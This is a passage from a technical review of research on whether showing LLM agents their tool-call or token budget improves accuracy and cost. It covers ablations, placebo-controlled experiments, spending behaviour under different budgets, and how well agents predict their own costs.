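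For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the plain ReAct agent the same amount of money as BATS, running it several times and taking the most common answer. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate at every level of spending they tested. A cheaper version of BATS, which stops at the first answer that passes verification, reached 37% accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH for about 23 cents per question. Repeated ReAct runs needed more than 50 cents to do as well. This is the best evidence that BATS uses money efficiently, because it compares actual spending.

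It is less clear how much of the gain comes from budget awareness. The group removed parts of the version that stops early, and their results make it possible to build the system up from the plain agent:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro, budget 100 | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| BATS without planner or verifier | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.5% |
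| BATS without planner | 17.0% | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| BATS without verifier | 15.4% | 37.7% | 22.0% |
| BATS, stopping at first verified answer | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| BATS, using the whole budget | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |

Without its planner and verifier, BATS is essentially a ReAct agent with Budget Tracker, and its scores on the first two benchmarks match that agent's exactly. On BrowseComp, the display and its advice account for 2.0 of the 12.0 points gained. The planner and verifier add 4.1 points, and further attempts after the first verified answer add 5.9. On BrowseComp-ZH, the display accounts for about a tenth of the gain.

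The planner and verifier also read the budget, so some of their contribution may depend on it. The ablations do not include the test needed to find out, which would keep both but hide the remaining budget. Planning and checking might help about as much without budget information.

Small differences in these results mean little. In a separate test on BrowseComp-ZH, the version that stops early scored 37.4% with a budget of 200, below the 39.1% it scored here with a budget of 100. Removing only the planner also lowered the HLE-Search score more than removing both parts did, which is hard to explain except by chance.

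BATS saves some money by discarding all tool results but the latest. Keeping them all increased cached tokens from 393,000 to 918,000 per question, but raised the cost only from $1.10 to $1.20 because cached tokens are discounted. Accuracy stayed about the same.

*Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* (Daruki, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents CATS, a related Google system whose four authors all worked on BATS as well. They note that one long run tends to explore too little, while many parallel runs repeat the same tool calls. CATS guides how an agent divides its resources between the two. They report higher accuracy with fewer calls and lower cost on search benchmarks, but their abstract gives no figures to compare with the BATS results.

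### What could explain the gains

Budget Tracker shows the agent its remaining calls, but it also adds advice on strategy and a reminder to make the best use of its resources, and it lengthens the prompt. Any of these changes could raise accuracy. For example, an agent told to send three to five varied queries at a time might search better even if it never saw a budget.

Liu and colleagues did not test the numbers alone, the advice alone, or neutral text of the same length. The neutral text test matters because coding agents in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* solved 57.9% of tasks when told their budget, 60.7% when given an unrelated sentence, and 53.5% when given neither.

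The comparison also omits a simpler form of disclosure, which is to state the maximum number of tool calls in the agent's instructions. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) describes this as common practice for search agents, so many developers would want to know whether a running count is better than a single statement at the start. A comparison with an agent given no budget information cannot show this.

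The display may also help by getting agents to finish before they reach the cap. This could account for much of the large gain on SWE-bench Verified. It cannot account for the small gain of two points on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because no run without the display reached the limit of 100 searches.

If the main benefit is finishing on time, a single warning near the end might be enough. The scaffold in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) sends the agent an update each time it has used another tenth of its budget, and a separate instruction to finish once 90% is gone. An agent that received only the instruction to finish would be a good comparison for Budget Tracker under a tight cap.

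### An independent test

In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) tried Budget Tracker on questions about how large software projects work. The agent searches the project's files and writes an explanation, which another model grades. They used two small open models with 8 billion parameters, a budget of 29 tool calls and the original prompt, adapted to their tools.

| Model and benchmark | Score, without → with | Tool calls, without → with | Cost per 1,000 questions, without → with |
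|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-QA-Pro (out of 50) | 30.9 → 30.3 | 18.1 → 26.1 | $19.20 → $28.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-QA (out of 100) | 36.5 → 34.9 | 19.6 → 25.5 | $23.00 → $27.80 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SWE-QA-Pro (out of 50) | 35.8 → 35.8 | 14.7 → 14.9 | $17.80 → $19.70 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SWE-QA (out of 100) | 46.3 → 46.4 | 14.7 → 14.9 | $19.10 → $20.70 |

Qwen made 31% to 44% more calls and scored slightly lower. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model following the advice to explore broadly. Ministral worked much as before, but its runs cost 8% to 11% more, probably because the scaffold sent the added instructions again at every step. The cost calculation doesn't include the discount for cached text, which would reduce that increase.

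They also tested versions of both models that they had trained on runs by a stronger model. The display changed the number of calls by at most 6%. Scores rose by less than one point, and costs rose in all four comparisons.

These agents searched too long, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped too early on BrowseComp. When Choi and colleagues forced an answer after every step, the scores levelled off while many agents were still searching. In one case, the agent's answer after three calls was better than its answer after 26 more. Advice to explore broadly could help an agent that stops too early but would only waste money for one that already searches too long.

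The way runs ended may also have affected the results. When an agent reached the limit, this scaffold instructed it to answer with what it had found. Running out of calls therefore did little harm, so a display that helped the agent finish in time could improve results only slightly. The models were also much smaller than those in the original tests, so the results do not rule out a benefit for stronger models.

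### Limit or target

An agent that sees its budget may treat it as the most it can use or as the amount it should use. In the formal problem, the budget is only a limit. Budget Tracker's wording encourages the agent to use its budget, and BATS makes the budget a target in code by starting new attempts until the calls run out.

In the original tests, agents with the display used far fewer calls than a large budget allowed. On τ²-bench, they made 5.4 calls with a budget of 10 and 6.8 with a budget of 50. Compared with agents without the display, they made fewer calls at the tightest limit and slightly more at the looser ones. The coding agent likewise made 0.3 fewer calls at a budget of 50 and 1.5 more at 70. Qwen came much closer to treating the budget as a target, using about 26 of its 29 calls.

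Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, tested the question more directly by changing the stated budget on the same tasks. Every action in their benchmark has a price in abstract units. A local search costs 18 units, for example, and handing the question to a deep-research tool costs 260. On 72 questions, cheap searches were enough to find the answer, so a larger budget should not have changed anything. All three models spent more anyway:

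| Average spending (units) | Budget 90 | Budget 240 | Budget 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Gemini used the deep-research tool on 1.4% of these questions at the two smaller budgets and on 19.4% at the largest. The largest budget was more than five times the smallest, but the models' spending rose only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Sonnet and Gemini went over the smallest budget on average, so they did not reliably treat it as a limit.

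GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake on 115 other questions that did require deep research, which used about 322 units of budget. The model never chose deep research when its budget was 202 units, which was too small. It still chose it only once with 370 units and three times with 644, although both budgets were large enough. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to judge whether its evidence is sufficient as well as whether its budget covers the next step, and a display helps only with the second judgement.

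Some agents do stop when they have enough information. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions from a database of linked facts. The agent is told its budget at the start and warned after using about 80% of it. Raising the budget from 10 calls to 30 greatly improved accuracy and reduced the number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls, from 62 to 3 out of 148 on one dataset and from 118 to 11 out of 258 on a larger one. Beyond 30 calls, accuracy levelled off. Tool use also levelled off, at about 11 rounds on the first dataset and 13 on the second, even with a budget of 50 calls.

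Since models differ this much, showing an agent a generous budget carries some risk. A developer may set a limit of 100 calls only to stop an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent shown that limit may search more than it otherwise would. The developer can avoid this by enforcing the high limit without displaying it and showing the agent a lower figure, closer to what the task should need.

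## Randomised tests of telling an agent its budget

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi and colleagues at Louisiana Tech University separately varied the budget cap on coding agents and whether the agents were told about it. Some agents got an unrelated sentence of the same length in place of the budget, a control that Liu and colleagues did not include when they tested Budget Tracker. The cap sharply reduced the number of tasks the agents solved, and telling them about it helped no more than the unrelated sentence did.

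### The task and the five conditions

The agent has up to ten turns to repair a short Python program. On each turn it writes a complete new version, and the scaffold runs hidden tests on that version and reports only how many it passed. The agent solves the task if any version passes every test.

The main results come from 136 tasks in HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of small functions with bugs written by people. Another 18 tasks come from QuixBugs, a similar benchmark. The main model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, which ran in compressed form on ordinary processors. The study has 5,835 runs, including those used to choose the caps.

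Each of the 136 HumanEvalFix tasks ran under all five conditions, so no condition had easier tasks:

- no cap and no added sentence
- no cap, but a sentence stating a budget
- an enforced cap and no added sentence (a silent cap)
- an enforced cap and a placebo sentence
- an enforced cap and a sentence stating it

The budget sentence began "This task has a total budget of 1,532 tokens" and added that "all input and output tokens count toward it". The placebo began "This task is one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations" and ended "run on this system". Both came at the end of the agent's instructions.

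### How the group set the caps

The token count includes the full history every time the scaffold resends it, with no discount for cached tokens. The group had planned to set the caps at percentiles of the tokens used in practice runs, but under that rule the medium cap would have been too small for even a first attempt on seven of the eleven QuixBugs practice tasks.

They switched to setting caps as multiples of the tokens needed for one attempt. They estimated this amount as the 75th percentile of the tokens used in first attempts, and raised it where necessary so that every practice task had enough for one attempt. The tight, medium and generous caps were one, two and four times this amount, or 766, 1,532 and 3,064 tokens for HumanEvalFix. They later raised that benchmark's tight cap to 1,000 tokens because 24 of its 164 tasks could not start with 766.

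The scaffold also does not start an attempt unless 512 tokens are left for the reply. Under the medium cap, the tokens already spent plus the next prompt therefore had to fit within 1,020 tokens, even for an agent that read "1,532 tokens".

Nabi and colleagues froze their protocol on 5 August 2026, before collecting the main data, and logged every later change with its date. They did not deposit it in a public registry. The main test in the protocol compared the budget sentence with the placebo at the medium cap. They predicted that agents told the cap would solve at least as many tasks and waste fewer tokens.

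The biggest change was to the tasks. The group had planned to run the main test with a leading commercial model on issues from large software projects, but could not afford it, so they used HumanEvalFix instead. They also reduced the test feedback to the number of tests passed, because agents with detailed feedback had solved the task in 26 of 27 pilot runs, mostly on the first attempt. They made these changes before looking at any affected results, and the outcome contradicted their prediction, so there is little reason to suspect that they tuned the experiment towards it. But the changes made the test narrow, because an agent that learns only how many tests it passed has little to plan with, whatever its budget.

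### What the cap cost

The table shows the results at the medium cap, with 544 runs per condition:

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget sentence | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget sentence | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

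The silent cap lowered the share of tasks solved by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. Each additional task that the uncapped agent solved took about 47,000 tokens, forty times the average for a task solved under the cap.

The twelvefold saving depends partly on the uncapped runs' hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which 136 of the 544 runs reached. Those 136 runs probably used most of the tokens in that condition. With a lower ceiling, the uncapped agent would have used fewer tokens and might have solved nearly as many tasks.

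On QuixBugs, agents solved 63.0% of tasks when capped at one attempt, 70.8% at two and 82.4% at four. The silent two-attempt cap lowered the solve rate there by 23.6 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task by a factor of 4.6.

How much a cap reduces the share of tasks solved also depends on whether unfinished work is submitted or discarded. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) replays recorded runs of coding agents on large software projects and calculates what different stopping rules would have done. Ending runs at the 75th percentile of normal run lengths would have cut costs by 13% to 21%, but lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points. If the scaffold had submitted the agent's current patch at the cap instead of discarding it, that drop would have been at most 4.3 points for the same saving.

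Replays like this are enough to estimate the effect of a cap the agent isn't told about, because its behaviour up to the cap stays the same. Measuring the effect of telling the agent about the cap requires new runs, since the message could change everything it does afterwards.

### Why the placebo changes the conclusion

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under a cap: budget sentence against no sentence | +4.4 | +0.7 to +8.1 |
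| Under a cap: placebo against no sentence | +7.2 | +4.0 to +10.5 |
| Under a cap: budget sentence against placebo | −2.8 | −6.2 to +0.7 |
| Without a cap: budget sentence against no sentence | +2.9 | +0.7 to +5.1 |

Telling agents their budgets raised the share of tasks solved by 4.4 points, with an interval that excludes zero. But a placebo sentence with no information about the budget raised it by 7.2 points, so the improvement apparently did not come from knowing the budget. Without the placebo, most readers would have concluded that agents work better when they know their budgets.

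The uncapped gain of 2.9 points is open to the same objection, and here the group ran no placebo to check it.

The interval for the main comparison runs from −6.2 to +0.7, so the data rule out all but a very small benefit over the placebo but do not rule out harm. Nabi and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect under 10 points would be too small to matter, and by that standard the tested sentence and the placebo are equivalent. That threshold is generous, though, since many companies would care about losing four points.

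The experiment's weak point is its placebo, a sentence saying that the model is taking part in an evaluation and that the task is program repair. Either fact could change how the model behaves. If either raised scores, the comparison makes disclosure look worse than it is. The researchers tried only one placebo wording and propose repeating the experiment with several that differ in length, tone and topic.

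Other evidence suggests that the form of a prompt can matter as much as its content. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) had very small coding models retry 40 problems they had failed. One prompt described the kind of error the model had made, and a placebo kept the same format without the useful content. Models passed the visible tests on 10 problems with the real description and 12 with the placebo. The sample is too small to show that the two prompts work equally well, but there is no sign that the content helped.

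Savings from a single added sentence can also shrink in a second test. In a pilot for *Done, But Still Working*, an instruction to keep the written reasoning to two short sentences cut costs by 13% to 23%, but in a preregistered test on 115 new tasks the saving was 3.9%.

### The tight cap

QuixBugs had given a hint that disclosure might help at the tightest cap, where it appeared to add 7.4 points on a small sample. The group followed this up on HumanEvalFix with 408 runs per condition:

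| Cap | No added sentence | Placebo | Budget sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight (1,000 tokens) | 57.4% | 61.5% | 57.4% |
| Medium (1,532 tokens) | 53.5% | 60.7% | 57.9% |

The apparent advantage reversed, and the solve rate was 4.2 points lower for agents that read the budget than for those that read the placebo (interval −8.1 to −0.2). This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the group did not adjust the interval for multiple testing, so the result is only weak evidence that telling an agent its budget does harm.

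In the first column, agents under a silent cap solved more tasks when the cap was tighter, which the paper does not discuss. The tighter cap can't have caused the improvement, because an agent that doesn't know about a cap works the same way until it is stopped, and a tighter cap only stops it sooner. Either chance or some difference between the two batches of runs must have shifted the result by about four points, which is as large as the effects of disclosure.

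This makes the size of the placebo effect uncertain. It was 7.2 points at the medium cap and 4.1 at the tight cap. Compared with adding no sentence, the budget sentence gained 4.4 points at the medium cap and nothing at the tight cap. It did worse than the placebo at both caps, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the odd figure.

In other tests of budgets, random variation has looked like an effect of the limits. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the model Nemotron-3-Ultra solved 21 of 30 problems under the standard limits and scored higher under other limits, which made the limits seem to matter. But when the researchers ran the standard limits twice more, the model solved 27 both times.

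### Countdowns and other wordings

Nabi and colleagues also tried telling the agent more, or telling it more often. Each of these versions had 138 runs at the medium cap:

| Added text | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Remaining tokens, updated every turn | 58.0% |
| Neutral log message every turn | 58.7% |
| Budget, plus an instruction to plan and stay within it | 56.5% |
| Budget, plus a warning that exceeding it ends the attempt | 54.3% |
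| Budget, minus the 512 tokens held in reserve | 58.7% |

None did noticeably better than the plain budget sentence (57.9%). With so few runs, a difference of several points could be chance, so these results rule out only a large benefit. The countdown also changed only once or twice for an agent whose budget covered about two attempts, whereas an agent with Budget Tracker might see its number change dozens of times.

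The researchers then changed the names of the functions in 46 tasks, in case the model had memorised the originals. Without a cap, the share of tasks solved fell from 77.2% to 59.8%. Under a cap, agents that read the budget were 7.1 points behind the placebo group with the original names and 3.2 points ahead with the new ones. The sample is again too small to conclude much from the reversal.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap, regardless of its instructions. Its results therefore can't show whether disclosing the budget helps, and the finding that disclosure does not help rests on one model.

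### Why Budget Tracker's results differ

Budget Tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points on web search and by 18.6 points on software issues at the tightest cap. The two studies differ in at least seven ways, and researchers have tested only some of them:

| Difference | Placebo experiment | Budget Tracker | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Unrelated sentence | No added text | Yes, on short repairs |
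| Timing | At the start, or every turn | After every tool call | Yes, on short repairs |
| Advice | None, or one sentence | A strategy for each of four budget levels | Only the one sentence |
| Length of run | About one to four attempts | Budgets of 10 to 100 calls | No |
| Unit | Tokens | Tool calls | No |
| Model | One open model | Gemini and Claude models | No |
| Finishing | Scaffold tests every version | Agent must give its answer or submit its repair | No |

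The choice of comparison group could explain all of Budget Tracker's gains on web search. Liu and colleagues in effect compared the budget sentence with no sentence, and Nabi's group also found a gain in that comparison. All nine search gains are smaller than either placebo effect on HumanEvalFix. But it would be wrong to subtract the placebo effects from the search gains, because Gemini 2.5 Pro may hardly react to an extra sentence. İşcan cites research showing that small models are the most sensitive to prompt format.

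The gain of 18.6 points on software issues is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may come from agents submitting their work before the cap. That could not matter in the repair experiment, where the scaffold tested each version as soon as the agent wrote it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) used mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold in Liu's coding test, and added to every tool result a count of the commands used so far. Without the count, agents tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. The paper reports no figures for this, but its count came without Budget Tracker's advice, which suggests that a number alone can help an agent finish.

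If that is the explanation, a developer could get much of the benefit without telling the agent its budget, by having the scaffold submit whatever work exists when the agent reaches the cap. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing Budget Tracker with automatic submission at the same cap.

The budget's unit may matter because an agent can count its tool calls but has no reliable way to count its tokens. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that even strong agents can be poor at judging how much budget they still need. An agent told it has 1,532 tokens may not realise that this is enough for about two attempts, while "two attempts left" would be clear. Nabi's group say that whether the unit matters is an open question, and suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on turns.

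The agents also differed greatly in how far they could adapt their behaviour to a budget. A search agent can use its budget to decide whether to search or read, how many queries to send and when to give up on a lead. The repair agent writes one program per turn, so almost the only way it can save tokens is to write less, and perhaps no message about the budget could have helped it much.

Some evidence suggests that the model matters. In the independent test by Choi and colleagues, the full Budget Tracker prompt brought almost no benefit to two open models with 8 billion parameters. But their test also used a different task and a scaffold that ended runs differently.

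Adding one sentence of advice about planning did not help the repair agent. But that sentence was far less specific than Budget Tracker's instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about whether those instructions work.

The two results are therefore compatible. Telling an agent its budget may help when it has fifty commands and must remember to submit, but not when it has two attempts and no choices to make. Nabi's group have prepared a test of the same five conditions on issues in large software projects, where the agent has a different number of actions and has choices to make, but have not yet run it.

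An agent can also end a run too soon by wrongly deciding that it has finished. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to produce cheap tools for large data-processing jobs, and 39 of the 60 runs ended because the agent declared the job complete. One agent saw a shortened view of a file with millions of records, ignored a warning that the view was incomplete, and concluded that the file held only 49. It stopped with almost 4.95 million tokens unused. Seeing its budget might have made the agent suspicious, but it might also have had no effect.

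### Stating the remaining calls or leaving them to be worked out

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can work out for itself how many tool calls it can still afford. They asked models to describe 500 people, places and other named things, one at a time. For each, the model could answer from memory or pay for a web search. A single budget of $10,000 covered all 500, and the price of a search varied from nothing to $10,000.

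Both versions of the prompt gave the price, the total budget, the number of questions already answered and the number of searches made so far. Only one version also stated how many searches remained:

**searches remaining = (budget − price × searches made) ÷ price, rounded down**

For instance, at $50 per search, a model that has made 120 searches has spent $6,000 and can afford 80 more. In the other version, the model had to do this calculation itself. Neither version enforced the limit, so the researchers could see whether models kept to it on their own.

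When the prompt stated how many searches were left, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 hardly responded to the price. When the models had to calculate this number themselves, none controlled their searching.

Stating a countable limit therefore changed behaviour, whereas the token budgets in the repair experiment barely did. This is good evidence that developers should do the arithmetic in code. It is also a reason not to rely on disclosure to enforce a limit, because even models that could read the exact number of searches left kept searching past the limit. The test has no placebo, but the mere addition of a sentence to the prompt seems unlikely to explain why models spent less as the price went up.

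Searching less is only useful if the model still makes the searches that improve its answers. To measure this, Wu and colleagues had each model answer every question both with and without a search. The difference between the two scores shows how much the search helped, and it is sometimes negative. Asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B gave a fully accurate description of the colour from memory. With search results, it wrote about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and its accuracy score fell from 1 to 0.58.

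For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the 350 answers that were weak without it and made 32% of the 150 strong ones worse. An ideal policy would have searched on 61% of the questions and scored 0.81. When the model decided for itself, without any budget, it searched on 30% and scored 0.72.

Under a budget, the searches the models chose matched the most valuable ones only weakly. Most models also gained slightly less from searching when the prompt stated the cost than when it did not. Cost information may therefore lead models to search less without helping them choose better searches.

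Part of this shortfall was unavoidable. The ideal policy is based on the value of all 500 searches, but the model gets one question at a time, with no information about whether the budget would be more useful on a later one. The researchers also counted only each model's first searches, up to the limit, so a model that used up its budget early got no credit for later searches.

They had more success with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether it needs help with a question. When the budget covered searches for 40% of the questions, searching for those with the highest predicted need matched or beat the model's own choices for all six open models. The largest gain was five points, for Mistral, which had not been searching at all. Unlike the models, the classifier had the advantage of ranking all the questions before any search took place.

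Budget Tracker sets a separate limit for each question, so its agents never have to divide a shared budget among questions. For a company with a monthly budget to divide, the results suggest leaving the allocation to software outside the model.

### Design choices when every agent sees its budget

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, studied search agents whose scaffold displays the remaining searches and tokens at every step and removes the search tool when the searches run out. Every agent sees its budget, so the study shows how much other choices matter under a displayed limit, but not whether seeing the budget helps.

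They ran six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o4-mini, on about 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The figures below are averages over the six models:

| Searches allowed | TriviaQA (single facts) | HotpotQA (combining sources) | 2WikiMultihopQA (harder combinations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 56.1% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 71.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 75.1% | 28.5% |
| Unlimited | 76.6% | 74.9% | 34.4% |

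McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy levels off after about three searches. The averages support this only for HotpotQA. On the other two benchmarks, removing the limit added another 4.5 and 5.9 points. However, an unlimited agent may make many more than four searches, so each extra search could still add less than the last.

On HotpotQA, three of the models did worse without a limit than with a limit of three searches. Qwen3 14B scored 69.4% with the limit and 64.5% without it. The extra searches may have distracted it, or seeing a limit may have made it choose its queries more carefully. The study can't separate these explanations, because changing the limit also changed what the agent was told about it. Separating them would require a limit that the agent isn't told about, like the one Nabi's group used.

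Improving the search results helped more than improving the plan. On HotpotQA, starting from a simple keyword search:

| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Asking the agent to plan before searching | 5.7 |
| Asking it to review its progress | 4.7 |
| Adding search by meaning to the keyword search | 6.4 |
| Adding search by meaning and re-ranking the results | 9.3 |

In re-ranking, a second, small model scores 100 candidate passages and passes the best five to the agent. The agent reads no more text than before, so the gain requires few extra tokens. None of the changes added more than 1.1 points for o4-mini, which already reasons at length.

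The token limit had a less predictable effect. Raising it from 4,000 to 16,000 added about 28 points on HotpotQA, averaged over the five models tested at both limits, but less than 4 points on either of the other benchmarks. McCleary and Ghawaly suggest that HotpotQA requires more reasoning after the agent has found its sources, while the difficulty in 2WikiMultihopQA is finding them.

They recommend that developers first decide how many searches to allow, then improve the quality of the results, and raise the token limit only if the task requires combining a lot of evidence. Better search results added 9.3 points, several times what Budget Tracker added on web search. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differ, but a developer with time for only one improvement would probably gain more from improving the search tool than from rewording the budget.

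## Whether agents can predict what a task will cost

An agent can ration a budget only if it has some idea of what the rest of the task will need. Several groups have asked agents to predict what they will spend and compared the predictions with what the agents then spent. The predictions of token use are poor and usually too low.

### How much coding agents spend

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted every issue four times in the OpenHands scaffold. On average, a run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn coding question. Most of the tokens the agents used were input tokens.

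The same agent can spend very different amounts on the same issue. On average, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Costs also varied most from run to run on issues that were expensive on average.

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each issue by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Differences in difficulty between issues can't explain this, since the comparison is between runs of the same issue. But a run may be expensive because it is going badly, so the result does not show that stopping expensive runs early would be harmless.

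Some models also used many tokens on issues they could not solve. All eight models solved the same 230 issues and failed the same 100. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on the shared failures than on the shared successes, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more.

Human judgement is only a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Experts had estimated how long each issue would take a professional developer, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the tokens used was 0.32. On about 11% of the issues rated at more than an hour, agents used fewer tokens than on the average issue rated at under 15 minutes.

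### Estimates before the work starts

Bai and colleagues then had the agents predict their own token use. Each agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but had to give an estimate instead of a repair. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for about 15% of the variation between issues, which may be enough to flag some expensive tasks but not to predict their cost accurately. All the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, where actual use ran into the millions.

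The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the models' answers towards that number. Removing the example made the predictions worse. For the two models that still followed the instructions, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.21, and their underestimates got larger.

Estimates also cost money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task itself, so a user would have done better to skip the estimate and run the task. Sonnet 4.5's estimates cost about a third as much as the task, and GPT-5.2's less than 6% as much.

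Agents are overconfident about success as well. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. The two errors may be related, because an agent that expects its first repair to work will not budget for a second.

### How BAGEN tests estimates during a run

An agent halfway through a task knows more than it did at the start. *BAGEN*, the June 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, therefore asks for a new estimate after every turn:

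1. The agent attempts the task without a budget limit, while the researchers record each turn, its cost and the final outcome.
2. They show the same model the record up to a certain turn, along with a summary of what it has used so far and a budget for the whole task.
3. The model gives a range for the remaining cost, or declares that it can no longer finish within the budget.
4. They repeat this for every turn except the last, and compare each answer with what the recorded run went on to spend.

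If the run succeeded within the budget, a range that contains the true remaining cost earns:

**score = 1 − (top of range − bottom of range) ÷ true remaining cost**

The score cannot fall below zero, and a range that misses the true cost scores zero. Suppose the run went on to use 1,000 more tokens:

| Model's answer | Contains 1,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 950–1,050 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 800–1,300 | Yes | 0.5 |
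| 500–1,500 | Yes | 0 |
| 300–800 | No | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | 0 |

The formula gives higher scores to narrower ranges, so a model cannot do well by giving a range wide enough to always be right. But even a range that covers only the ordinary variation between runs can score low. An agent restarted from the same point might use 700 tokens or 1,400, and a range covering both would score only 0.3 if the actual run used 1,000. Some of the misses in the results below therefore reflect randomness between runs, which no forecaster could remove.

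Lin and colleagues used four environments. The last column shows how often the ranges contained the true remaining cost on successful runs, from the worst model to the best.

| Environment | Task | Budget | Ranges containing the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 9–46% |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens | 0–37% |
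| SWE-bench | Repair software issues | Median token use of each model's runs | 7–44% |
| Warehouse | Manage a distributor's stock and cash for about five months | Money, time and storage space | 17–50% |

The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They ran with little or no reasoning and could write at most 800 tokens per reply, so the same models might estimate better if allowed to reason for longer.

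In the three token environments, the estimates count each token only once, as Anthropic's task budgets do, so even a perfect estimate would not predict the bill.

### Low estimates and late warnings

In all 20 pairings of model and environment, and at every stage of the run, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. A long tail of expensive runs would produce some of this imbalance even for a careful forecaster, but Lin and colleagues also found that weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones in the same environment, which suggests overconfidence.

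The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Their judgement changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget could still be saved.

More evidence did not always improve the estimates. Gemini's score for judging whether a Sokoban task was still possible was 21.9 points higher over the whole run than on the first turn, but Qwen's score for the same judgment on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

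On Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that assumes the average spending per turn so far will continue, which a developer could run in a line of code at no cost. The models mostly beat the rule at predicting storage space, but the rule was often as good at predicting money.

Being good at a task did not make a model good at estimating its cost. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet 4.6. How weak the link is overall is less clear, because Lin and colleagues give the same correlation of about 0.35 for three different pairs of measures:

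- task success and how often the ranges contained the true cost
- task success and judging whether the task was still possible
- judging whether the task was still possible and how often the ranges contained the true cost

Correlations can be calculated from their published results for the 15 pairings of model and environment that have a success rate. Task success has a correlation of about 0.44 with how often the ranges were right, and about 0.45 with how accurately the agent judged whether the task was still possible. The first correlation depends on Qwen, the weakest agent in all three environments. Without Qwen it is about zero, so there is no sign that the better agents among the four stronger models give more accurate ranges.

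### Stopping when the model predicts failure

A poor estimator can still save money if its warnings are usually right. Lin and colleagues simulated a rule that ends a run the first time the model classifies it as impossible. Depending on the model, the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings apply only to failed runs. If failed runs account for half of total spending, the rule would cut the total by 14% to 32%. The savings also do not seem to include the cost of the estimates, for which the model has to read the history once more after each turn.

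The averages hide large differences between environments:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, lowest to highest model | False alarms, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 |
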